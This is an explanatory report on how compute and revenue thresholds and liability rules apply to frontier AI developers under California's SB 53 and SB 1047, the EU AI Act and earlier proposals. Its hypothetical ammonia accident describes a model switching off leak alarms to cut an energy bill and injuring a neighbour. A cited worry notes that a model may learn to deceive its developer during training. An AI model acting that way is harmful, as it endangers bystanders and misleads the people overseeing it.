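# Size thresholds and liability in frontier AI regulation, from the proposals of 2016 to the bills of 2026

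## What a size threshold does in an AI law

A size threshold is a number in a law above which a duty begins to apply. In laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the threshold may be based on the computing power or money that a developer spent on training a model, or on the developer's yearly revenue, research spending, staff or users. A company above the threshold may have to publish a safety plan, report accidents to a public office, submit to an audit or, under some bills, pay for the harm that its models cause. By late 2026 the European Union and several US states had enacted laws with such thresholds, most of them aimed at the small group of firms that build the most capable general-purpose models.

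Size thresholds in law are much older than AI. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, a business with less than $500,000 in yearly gross revenue falls outside the act's "enterprise coverage" and its record-keeping duties, which spares small firms some paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites this example alongside a much larger threshold. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, so the regulator focuses on the few firms whose failure could hurt everybody else.

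The known proposals on AI liability from around 2016 had no company-size threshold. Whether size-based rules have failed to pass depends a good deal on the duty they impose, because legislatures have treated a duty to publish a document quite differently from a duty to pay for an accident.

### The parts of a threshold rule

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. A working statute needs several other parts, and California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, has all of them. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws.

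The act sets two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a US think tank, likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A general-purpose model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who has trained one, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year becomes a "large frontier developer" and takes on most of the act's duties.

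The act counts the revenue of the developer "together with its affiliates", and an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same controller. So a laboratory that earns $40 million a year inside a group that earns $30 billion is a large frontier developer. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's note, suggests that affiliates might include major investors. Under the act's text, that depends on whether the investor's stake amounts to control, a word the act does not define.

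Without a clause that counts related entities together, a company could split itself into pieces that each stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that other fields of law already address this, for example through the common-control tests of banking regulation. For thresholds that apply to models, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) closes the same gap by treating several legal entities in formal partnership as one developer.

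SB 53 imposes more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as its intended uses, languages and restrictions, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the act lists.

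Last, somebody has to enforce the rule. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which runs up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the act but faces no fine under that clause. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the rule, and its powers over the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026, according to its AI Act Service Desk.

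Laws also differ in who may change the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, contrasts the European Union with California. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, which does not require a new statute. California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. The state's Department of Technology sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change the threshold.

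### Why lawmakers use a proxy

Lawmakers concerned about harm use thresholds such as 10^26 operations because they cannot measure harm in advance. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. A model does not suddenly become more dangerous at the 10^26th operation, but a statute has to make clear whether it covers each company. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that if a statute is unclear, some companies overcomply out of caution, while others undercomply without meaning to and are penalized.

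The usual solution is a proxy, a countable quantity that tends to rise with the thing that matters. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of compute but call it a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error at predicting data), loss with the model's capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches much the same conclusion. The preamble to the EU AI Act similarly describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*).

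The advantages of compute as a metric are mostly practical. Bommasani and colleagues list three considerations for any metric: when the figure becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. A developer estimates its compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. Results on tests of dangerous capabilities exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. The timing limits what a law can demand, because a developer that learns after release that it is over the threshold can no longer change how it handled its training data. The EU also relies on compute being known early. *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), another passage of the preamble, explains that providers plan their computing resources ahead and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. They then have two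 weeks to notify the authorities.

Outside checking is the easiest consideration to forget. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let each company decide whether the rule applied to it, and a great many decided it did not. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to weigh all three considerations whenever it reviews the act's definitions.

A crude proxy also limits the requirements a legislature can reasonably attach to it. Heim and Koessler divide the design of a rule into five interdependent questions: which risks, which models, which metric, which value of the metric, and which requirements. They argue that the cruder the metric is, the less burdensome and less final the requirement should be. Compute should therefore, in their view, serve as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, and closer tests should determine what safety measures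 the developer must take.

Under EU law, a model over the size threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider may try to rebut that presumption by showing that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. SB 53's threshold is conclusive, so a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 training operations has no procedure for arguing that the model is harmless.

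### Model, company or use

A rule can be based on the model, the company that makes it, or how people use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare these approaches, which they call model-based, entity-based and use-based regulation.

The EU's line for general-purpose models is model-based. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets it at 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the Californian figure, whoever the developer is and whatever it earns. For an entity-based rule, Ball and Ramakrishnan supply sample wording of their own: a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. A use-based rule ignores both figures. Under another part of the EU's AI Act, software can count as "high-risk" because of its purpose, and employment is one of the listed purposes that Data Protection Report's *Is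 my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) discusses. A small program that sorts job applications may qualify while a far larger model that writes poems does not. (The EU has since postponed these high-risk duties through an amending regulation, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026.)

The best trigger depends on where one thinks the danger arises. Discrimination in hiring arises when an employer uses an AI tool, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute thresholds will usually make no sense for that kind of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about risks that arise during development, such as a model learning in training to deceive its developer, which a user has little chance of detecting. They also think use-based rules spread the burden very widely. On their reading, Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, was so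 broad that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

They argue for looking at the company because some failures aren't tied to a particular model. A firm may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems. Bommasani and colleagues, writing a few weeks earlier, advise against generic company-level tests. A small firm can build a very influential model (they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek), and a headcount or revenue threshold would miss it while catching big firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. Counting AI research spending instead of total revenue would exclude those big firms but would still miss the small one. SB 53 combines model and company tests. It doesn't cover a retailer with vast revenue and no frontier model, but it does cover a small laboratory that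 trains one, with lighter duties.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbour

The duties described so far apply before anything goes wrong. Liability determines who pays afterwards, and is easiest to explain with a hypothetical accident.

Suppose a developer called Northfield sells access to a large model. A cold-storage warehouse connects the model to its refrigeration controls and instructs it to cut the electricity bill. The model switches off the leak alarms because they keep halting the compressors. Ammonia escapes overnight and injures the lungs of a woman who lives next door. Four months earlier, Northfield's own testers had seen the model do the same thing in a simulation, but the company released it without fixing the problem.

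Under negligence, the neighbour must prove that Northfield owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, that this lapse caused the leak, and that the leak injured her. The test record is her best evidence, if she can get it. Without it, she needs experts to tell a court what a careful developer would have checked. That is not easy in this field. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier AI regulation, noted the lack of mature best practices for managing the risks. Northfield will also argue that the warehouse was the careless party.

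Under strict liability, Northfield could be liable even if it had tested the model diligently for a year. The neighbour would still have to prove that the model caused the leak and that the leak caused her injury.

A safe harbour works in the company's favour. A statute might, for example, protect any developer with a published safety plan and a clean independent audit. Northfield would produce both, and the parties would argue over whether it had really met the conditions. If it had, and the legislature had made the protection complete, the neighbour would lose her claim against Northfield even with the test record as evidence, and would have to claim against the warehouse instead. Toner and Fist give the existing example of US copyright law, which exposes a wide range of companies to potential liability but protects those that can show responsible behaviour, for instance by having a system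 for removing infringing material when notified.

None of this depends on size. The neighbour's injury is the same whether Northfield used 10^26 operations or a hundredth of that, and Heim and Koessler say that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should not hinge on compute thresholds. A legislature that ties liability to a threshold is therefore making a deliberate choice, as California's did in 2024 with SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the final bill, developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost would have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could have sought damages when a breach caused such harm. They add that the bill partly restated duties that the general law already imposed.

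### A duty to publish is not a duty to pay

SB 53 treats the same accident differently. If Northfield is a large frontier developer and ignored its own published framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty whether or not anybody was hurt. The act gives the neighbour no claim. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's analysis, says SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers. One injured person is also far below the 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk. The leak might still be reportable as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, but the act exempts such reports from California's public records law, so the neighbour could not obtain Northfield's report with a records request.

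She keeps any claim she already had, because SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies untouched. The published framework may even help her. If Northfield had promised in it to withhold any model that disabled safety equipment in testing, a court might treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened an expert group to design a policy framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 then passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and became law. SB 1047 would have both imposed liability on developers and required them to submit safety plans, so we cannot infer from the bills' outcomes alone which of these duties the governor objected to.

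## What was proposed around 2016, and what became of it

SB 1047 combined liability with a size threshold. None of the known proposals on AI liability from around 2016 made it depend on a company's size, though a forgotten bill or law review article may have done so. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, proposed basing liability on how autonomous a robot was and who had taught it. Matthew Scherer, an American attorney, proposed basing it on whether a public agency had certified the system. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, wanted safeguards to begin once development had passed a certain point, but did not discuss liability.

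### Strict liability for robots

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation, but it can ask the European Commission to do so. Delvaux wrote such a request for the Parliament's legal affairs committee in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft report dated 31 May. It concerned "smart" robots, which acquire autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt their behaviour to their surroundings and have some physical form. Driverless cars, drones and care robots fit that description well, but a language model on a website probably does not.

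Since 1985 an EU directive had allowed people injured by a defective product to claim from its producer without proving carelessness, but they still had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect had caused them damage. Delvaux doubted that this would work for robots that learn. Such a robot might learn harmful behaviour from its surroundings after leaving the factory and injure somebody, and the victim would have no manufacturing defect to point to. Her draft therefore proposed strict liability as the rule, under which the victim would have to prove only the damage and that the robot's behaviour had caused it.

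The draft divided responsibility according to the instructions given to the robot and its degree of autonomy. Other parties would bear less responsibility the more a robot could learn or act alone, and its "teacher" would bear more the longer its "education" had lasted. If a hospital had trained a delivery robot for six months and the robot then knocked over a patient, the hospital would bear more of the cost than if it had switched the robot on that morning, provided the accident came from the training and not from something the robot had learned by itself. Delvaux gave no formula for measuring autonomy or education, and a court would have had to decide for itself how to tell taught skills from self-taught ones.

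Under this rule, if a very autonomous robot lowers everyone else's share of the liability, nobody may have to pay for part of the victim's loss. Producers would have had to insure the autonomous robots they made, roughly as drivers insure cars, which would have covered some of that loss. A fund would have paid out where no insurance existed.

Delvaux also listed bolder options for the Commission to study. One would have capped claims for property damage, but not for other kinds of damage, at the amount in a robot's compensation fund. Another would have made the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with their own duty to make good the damage they caused. An EU-wide register, run by a new agency, would have let anyone who dealt with a robot look up its fund and the limits of its liability.

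None of these rules depended on company size. A two-person workshop and a car manufacturer would have had the same liability and the same duty to insure. The draft mentioned revenue only as a figure to report. Every business that used smart robots, whatever its size, would have had to disclose how many it had, how much it had saved in social security contributions by using them in place of people, and what share of its revenue came from robotics and AI. Delvaux proposed this disclosure with taxes and welfare funding in mind.

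### Certification in exchange for lighter liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed a statute called the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which would have created an agency to test AI systems and certify the safe ones. The agency could not have banned uncertified systems, but certification would have changed what an injured person had to prove in court.

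If the agency had certified a system, an injured person would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If a company sold or used a system commercially without a certificate, it would face strict liability. That liability would be "joint and several", meaning the victim could collect the full damages from any one company in the chain of development, distribution, sale or operation, which would then have to sue the others for their shares.

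In the ammonia accident described earlier, what the neighbour had to prove would depend on whether the model was certified. If it was, she would need Northfield's test record, or something as good, to show that the company had been careless. If it was not, strict liability would spare her that proof, and she could collect from either Northfield or the warehouse, whichever could pay. Scherer expected the parties to argue about whether the certificate applied, so he provided for a hearing before trial to establish whether the system still matched the certified version and, if not, who had changed it. The agency could also certify a system for some settings only, so a certificate for office work might not have protected Northfield in a cold store.

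Applicants would have to give the agency their complete source code, a description of every environment in which they had tested the system, and the results. The agency would then run its own tests. It would also keep a fund to pay people who won a negligence claim over a certified system if all the companies involved were insolvent. After any successful negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report on what had gone wrong, as US investigators do after an aviation accident.

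Scherer did not simply aim at large companies, partly because of how he thought people build AI. Nuclear plants and chemical works needed so much money and land that regulators could easily find them, but anyone with a fairly modern computer and an internet connection could contribute to AI from a garage or a dormitory. A threshold based on company size would miss those people. Later in the article, he qualified this view, noting that large firms were buying up the field (Google had paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014) and that their advantage would matter most if computing power turned out to be crucial. Computing power did prove crucial for the most capable models, and the EU AI Act's compute threshold rests on the same idea.

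Scherer came closest to a size threshold in his rules for testing. Developers need to test a system before they can apply for a certificate, so he exempted these tests from strict liability if they took place in a closed environment. He suggested that the agency's rules might bar tests on networked computers, on robots that can handle objects, or on systems "above a certain threshold of computational power". He gave no number, and the threshold would have applied to the machine, regardless of who owned it.

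A size threshold might have eased the scheme's burden on small firms. Preparing an application costs money, and some of that cost is presumably the same for a start-up as for Google. A start-up that could not afford to apply would face strict liability, which it could afford even less. Scherer's outline contains no discount or exemption for small firms. He offered it as the start of a conversation and described alternatives, including compulsory insurance and a licensing system like the one for new medicines. His basic idea, lighter liability in return for official approval, reappears in later bills that offer certified developers a safe harbour.

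### Safeguards past a checkpoint

In 2015 Sam Altman asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". His blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, listed suggestions that he admitted were not specific enough. Companies would periodically show a new regulator what their systems could do, without having to explain how. "Beyond a certain checkpoint", the regulator could require them to work only on computers cut off from any network, to have a person approve each iteration of self-improving software, and to let outsiders review parts of the code.

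Altman did not say what the checkpoint was. It seems to be a stage in the development of a system, which would make this a model-based rule without a numerical threshold. A company could not tell from his proposal whether it was covered, which is the problem LawAI warns drafters about. He also did not propose a company-size test, although he thought a well-funded group was more likely to build such a system than "a lone wolf in a garage". He expected much of the enforcement to come through funding, since most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws.

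He doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because the people involved would always be the weakest point. The post contains no rule about who pays if the safeguards fail, so it is closer to the later duties to test and report than to the liability bills.

### What the Parliament softened in 2017

Of these proposals, only Delvaux's was before a legislature, and her colleagues spent the next eight months rewriting it. The full Parliament adopted the result on 16 February 2017. The vote was 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), but 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The majority was large on either count, but the vote was not binding. The Commission could refuse Parliament's request as long as it gave reasons,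 EU Reporter explained.

The text that the European Parliament (2017) adopted dropped the draft's main proposal, which was to make strict liability the rule. Instead, it asked the Commission to study the matter in depth and choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person who was able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences, whether or not that person was negligent.

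The members also reversed the effect of autonomy on responsibility, though the wording is similar. Delvaux's draft reduced the responsibility of the people around a robot as its autonomy grew, whereas the adopted text increases the responsibility of its trainer. A new clause adds that, for the time being, a human must be responsible and not a robot. These changes close much of the gap in the draft, but they make the trainer answer for behaviour that he or she may have had little chance of foreseeing.

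The adopted text kept compulsory insurance, the fund and the register in some form, and kept electronic persons as an idea to explore "in the long run". The disclosure duties were already missing from the version the committee sent to the full Parliament in January, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). That version still mentioned a general basic income and a way for consumers to claim jointly against manufacturers, but the adopted text has neither. Delvaux told EU Reporter that she was disappointed with the liberal and conservative groups for refusing to consider the possible harm to the job market.

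The European Parliament dropped the duty to publish but kept strict liability as an option. Eight years later, California enacted a duty to publish after a bill that included liability had failed. The two cases are not very alike, since Delvaux's disclosures concerned jobs and taxes and California's concern safety, but they suggest that whether a disclosure duty passes depends on its subject as well as its burden.

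The committee asked for measures to help small and medium-sized companies and start-ups in robotics, but it did not exempt small firms from paying for damage.

### Operators of high-risk systems

The European Parliament returned to the subject on 20 October 2020 with a complete draft law. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) dropped the idea of electronic persons as unnecessary, on the ground that somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that causes the damage. It also moved the main burden of liability from the producer to the "operator", whose position it compared to a car owner's.

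A system could have two operators. The "frontend" operator benefits from the system's use and has some control over the risk, as the warehouse does in the ammonia case. The "backend" operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. A developer such as Northfield could well be a backend operator, unless the law on defective products already covered it as a producer.

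Liability would depend on whether the system was on the Commission's list of high-risk systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months. Operators of listed systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They could not defend themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an event outside anyone's control, would excuse them. Operators of all other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but the law would presume fault unless they disproved it, for instance by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every update. In a provision that resembles part of Scherer's scheme, an operator that chose a certified system would be presumed to have chosen with due care.

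The numbers in the text limited compensation and did not determine who was covered. An operator of a high-risk system would pay at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that led to economic loss. If one operation of a system hurt several people, they would share the maximum. Fifty deaths in a single accident would have brought each family no more than €40,000 under this law, although families could still have brought claims under product liability law. For such exceptional cases, the Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds, but it rejected a publicly funded scheme at EU level. The low ceiling made the insurance easier to sell, but the compensation would have been of little use in the disasters that the American bills of the 2020s address, where damage exceeds a billion dollars.

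The members wanted a "strictly proportionate approach" to start-ups and warned against insurance premiums high enough to block research. Yet the definition of an operator covers any person or company, with no minimum revenue or headcount, so a start-up running a listed system would have been strictly liable like everybody else. This would have been welcome for the ammonia victim. The Parliament mentioned people "in a neighbouring house" among those whom a high-risk system might endanger without their knowledge.

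### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a more modest AI Liability Directive, which left out the Parliament's strict liability and compulsory insurance and focused on how claimants prove their case. Its main provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025), would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts ask AI providers to hand over evidence, and presumed causation where a claimant met certain conditions. The directive aimed to give people harmed by AI about as much protection as people harmed by other technologies.

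In the ammonia case, the neighbour could have asked a court to obtain Northfield's test record. If she met the conditions, the court would have presumed the link between Northfield's carelessness and the leak unless Northfield rebutted it. *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, warned that such presumptions could strongly favour claimants. It also describes the directive as a minimum measure, which left much of the remaining law on such claims to each member state.

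On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this followed a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation. It says that American pressure may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, gave another reason, which was that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU.

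Some members of the Parliament welcomed the withdrawal. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* records that the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots rejected the proposal in an internal market committee opinion published on 24 February. The EPP wanted an assessment before any new legislation and stressed competitiveness and simpler rules.

There was also resistance. Poland, which chaired the member states' negotiations in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing work on the text, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the procedure, *AI liability directive*. This casts some doubt on the claim that no agreement was in sight, though willingness to keep negotiating is far from majority support. IPWatchdog described the episode as part of a continuing conflict between the technology lobby and consumer advocates.

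An obvious objection to Virkkunen's argument about fragmentation is that national rules differ with or without a minimum directive, but the directive at least sets a common minimum standard. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, partly to avoid fragmentation. If uneven rules were the main problem, the Commission could have proposed one. That would have meant asking governments to give up more of their own liability law, which they had shown little sign of wanting to do.

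The Commission confirmed the withdrawal at a meeting on 16 July 2025 and published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). None of the reasons given concerned how large a company had to be to be covered. The European case therefore fits poorly with the theory that size thresholds prevent AI liability rules from passing, since the Parliament's strict liability plans had no such threshold and never became law either. This is only one case, though, and the Parliament can only request legislation, so many of its ideas will never become law.

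The EU did reform its law on defective products. In 2020 the Parliament had also asked the Commission to update the 1985 directive on such products and settle whether digital content and services counted as products, without creating high costs and risks for small firms and start-ups. The revised Product Liability Directive was published in November 2024, applies from December 2026, and treats software as a product. The AI Liability Directive was meant to work alongside it, as Freshfields notes, and would have covered different claims. Under product liability, the neighbour can claim against Northfield without showing that anybody was careless, but she has to show that the model was defective. If the model was sound and the warehouse used it carelessly, she must rely on the national law of fault, without the help in proving her case that the withdrawn directive would have given her.

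## Measuring the model: training compute and training cost

The EU's AI Act, unlike the European liability proposals, imposes duties that depend on a model's size, so each provider (the act's word for a company that puts a model on the market) has to measure its own models.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs the network forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then runs the network backwards to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

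C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), for large "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. It overstates the compute of designs that use only some of their parameters at a time.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

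6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion. Leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens in early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025).

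A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may really have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be over the threshold without knowing it.

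### What 10^26 operations cost

The hardware method also converts operations into dollars. The Commission's worked examples use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that training runs at half that speed. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. A company with 20,000 chips would need nearly four months.

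The price of a chip-hour varies, so the table shows three assumed prices.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $225 million | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| $2 | $112 million | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| $1 | $56 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |

When an hour of chip time costs $2, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so the two thresholds are almost the same. As prices fall or chips get faster, the same number of operations costs less. California's SB 1047 covered a new model only if it passed both thresholds, so at $1 an hour a developer could have spent $90 million training a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations without the bill covering it. A law that uses compute alone would reach smaller and smaller companies as 10^26 operations became affordable to them.

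*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends that passing either the compute threshold or the cost threshold be enough, because a developer can reduce one quantity by increasing the other. For example, it can replace text written by people, which is expensive but takes no computing, with machine-generated text, which is cheap but takes a lot. Having both thresholds also helps when one figure is missing. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how many operations they took, but it will know from the invoice how much it paid.

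These dollar figures cover only the chips for a single training run, not staff, data or earlier attempts. They also depend on the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how many digits each operation handles. The European Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, but chips do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that trains this way reaches the threshold for less money.

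### The European presumption at 10^25

The EU also has a lower threshold. The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The threshold is only indicative. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations does not count as general-purpose, and neither does a model trained with the same number of operations that can only transcribe speech.

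Above 10^25, the act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then, not when training ends.

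To rebut the presumption, a provider sends its arguments with the notification. It must support them with evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a powerful model harmless, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it. The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells it that the arguments have been accepted, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change.

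The Commission reads "most advanced" as a standard that changes as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an outside estimate in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), and was among the most advanced models when it came out in 2023. A company that released an equally capable model today would have a good argument for an exemption, but it would have to make that argument for each model. Changing the threshold would exempt every such company at once.

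The act classifies even a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk once it has high-impact capabilities, judged by indicators and benchmarks. The European Commission had yet to specify those tests when it published its guidelines in 2025. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Both routes can extend the systemic-risk duties to a dangerous model that took little compute to train.

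Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses but not the duties for the largest models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

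### The American reporting threshold at 10^26

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call it the "first living example" of a compute threshold. The order also covered large computing clusters, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes as those with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips, which at half their peak speed could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks.

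Both numbers were provisional. Caputo explains that the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them with better definitions. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10^26 arbitrary, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that the European threshold, unlike the American one, had immediate relevance. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53 later adopted 10^26, so the number is still in force in American law, though at state level and with different duties.

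### Reasoning models

Some models now write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This improves their answers on hard problems, but it uses compute after training, and no compute threshold in force counts this use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 405-billion-parameter model in the example uses about 8 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a twentieth of that to write a 500-token reply. Its training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 operations in both cases.

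The thresholds therefore catch too little. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the second model's training compute would be a tenth of even the European threshold. Caputo thinks the act's phrase about computation "used for its training" would have to be "stretched quite far" to cover reasoning. He was writing in early 2025, when the press reported that the largest new training runs had disappointed their developers, though he acknowledged that others disputed those reports.

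Adding the computing that users consume would make the total depend on how many people use the model and what they ask. A provider could not know that figure before release, and a harmless but popular chatbot would soon pass any threshold. The proposals mostly keep the training count and add other measures alongside it. Caputo would have regulators also monitor data, computing at the time of use and advances in algorithms. *Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models while they run, largely through the cloud companies that host them. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. The paper rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and its ratings do not cover people who run models on their own hardware.

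### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computing. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and a student with 2 × 10^24. The European Commission does not count the teacher's training towards the student, even though the same company trained both, so the student stays well below the EU threshold unless generating its training data took a great deal of computing.

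*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count both, for a total of 5.2 × 10^25. It cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that served as a teacher. If a law accepted such accounts, developers would have a reason to shift as much of their work as possible into whatever the accounts leave out.

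Counting the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total can also push weak models over the threshold. If a company distilled its flagship into a modest model that runs on a phone, this stricter rule would count all of the flagship's training compute toward the phone model's total. The Commission's rule has the opposite problem of missing strong students. Only testing the student would show whether it is strong or weak, but a compute threshold is meant to classify a model before it can be tested.

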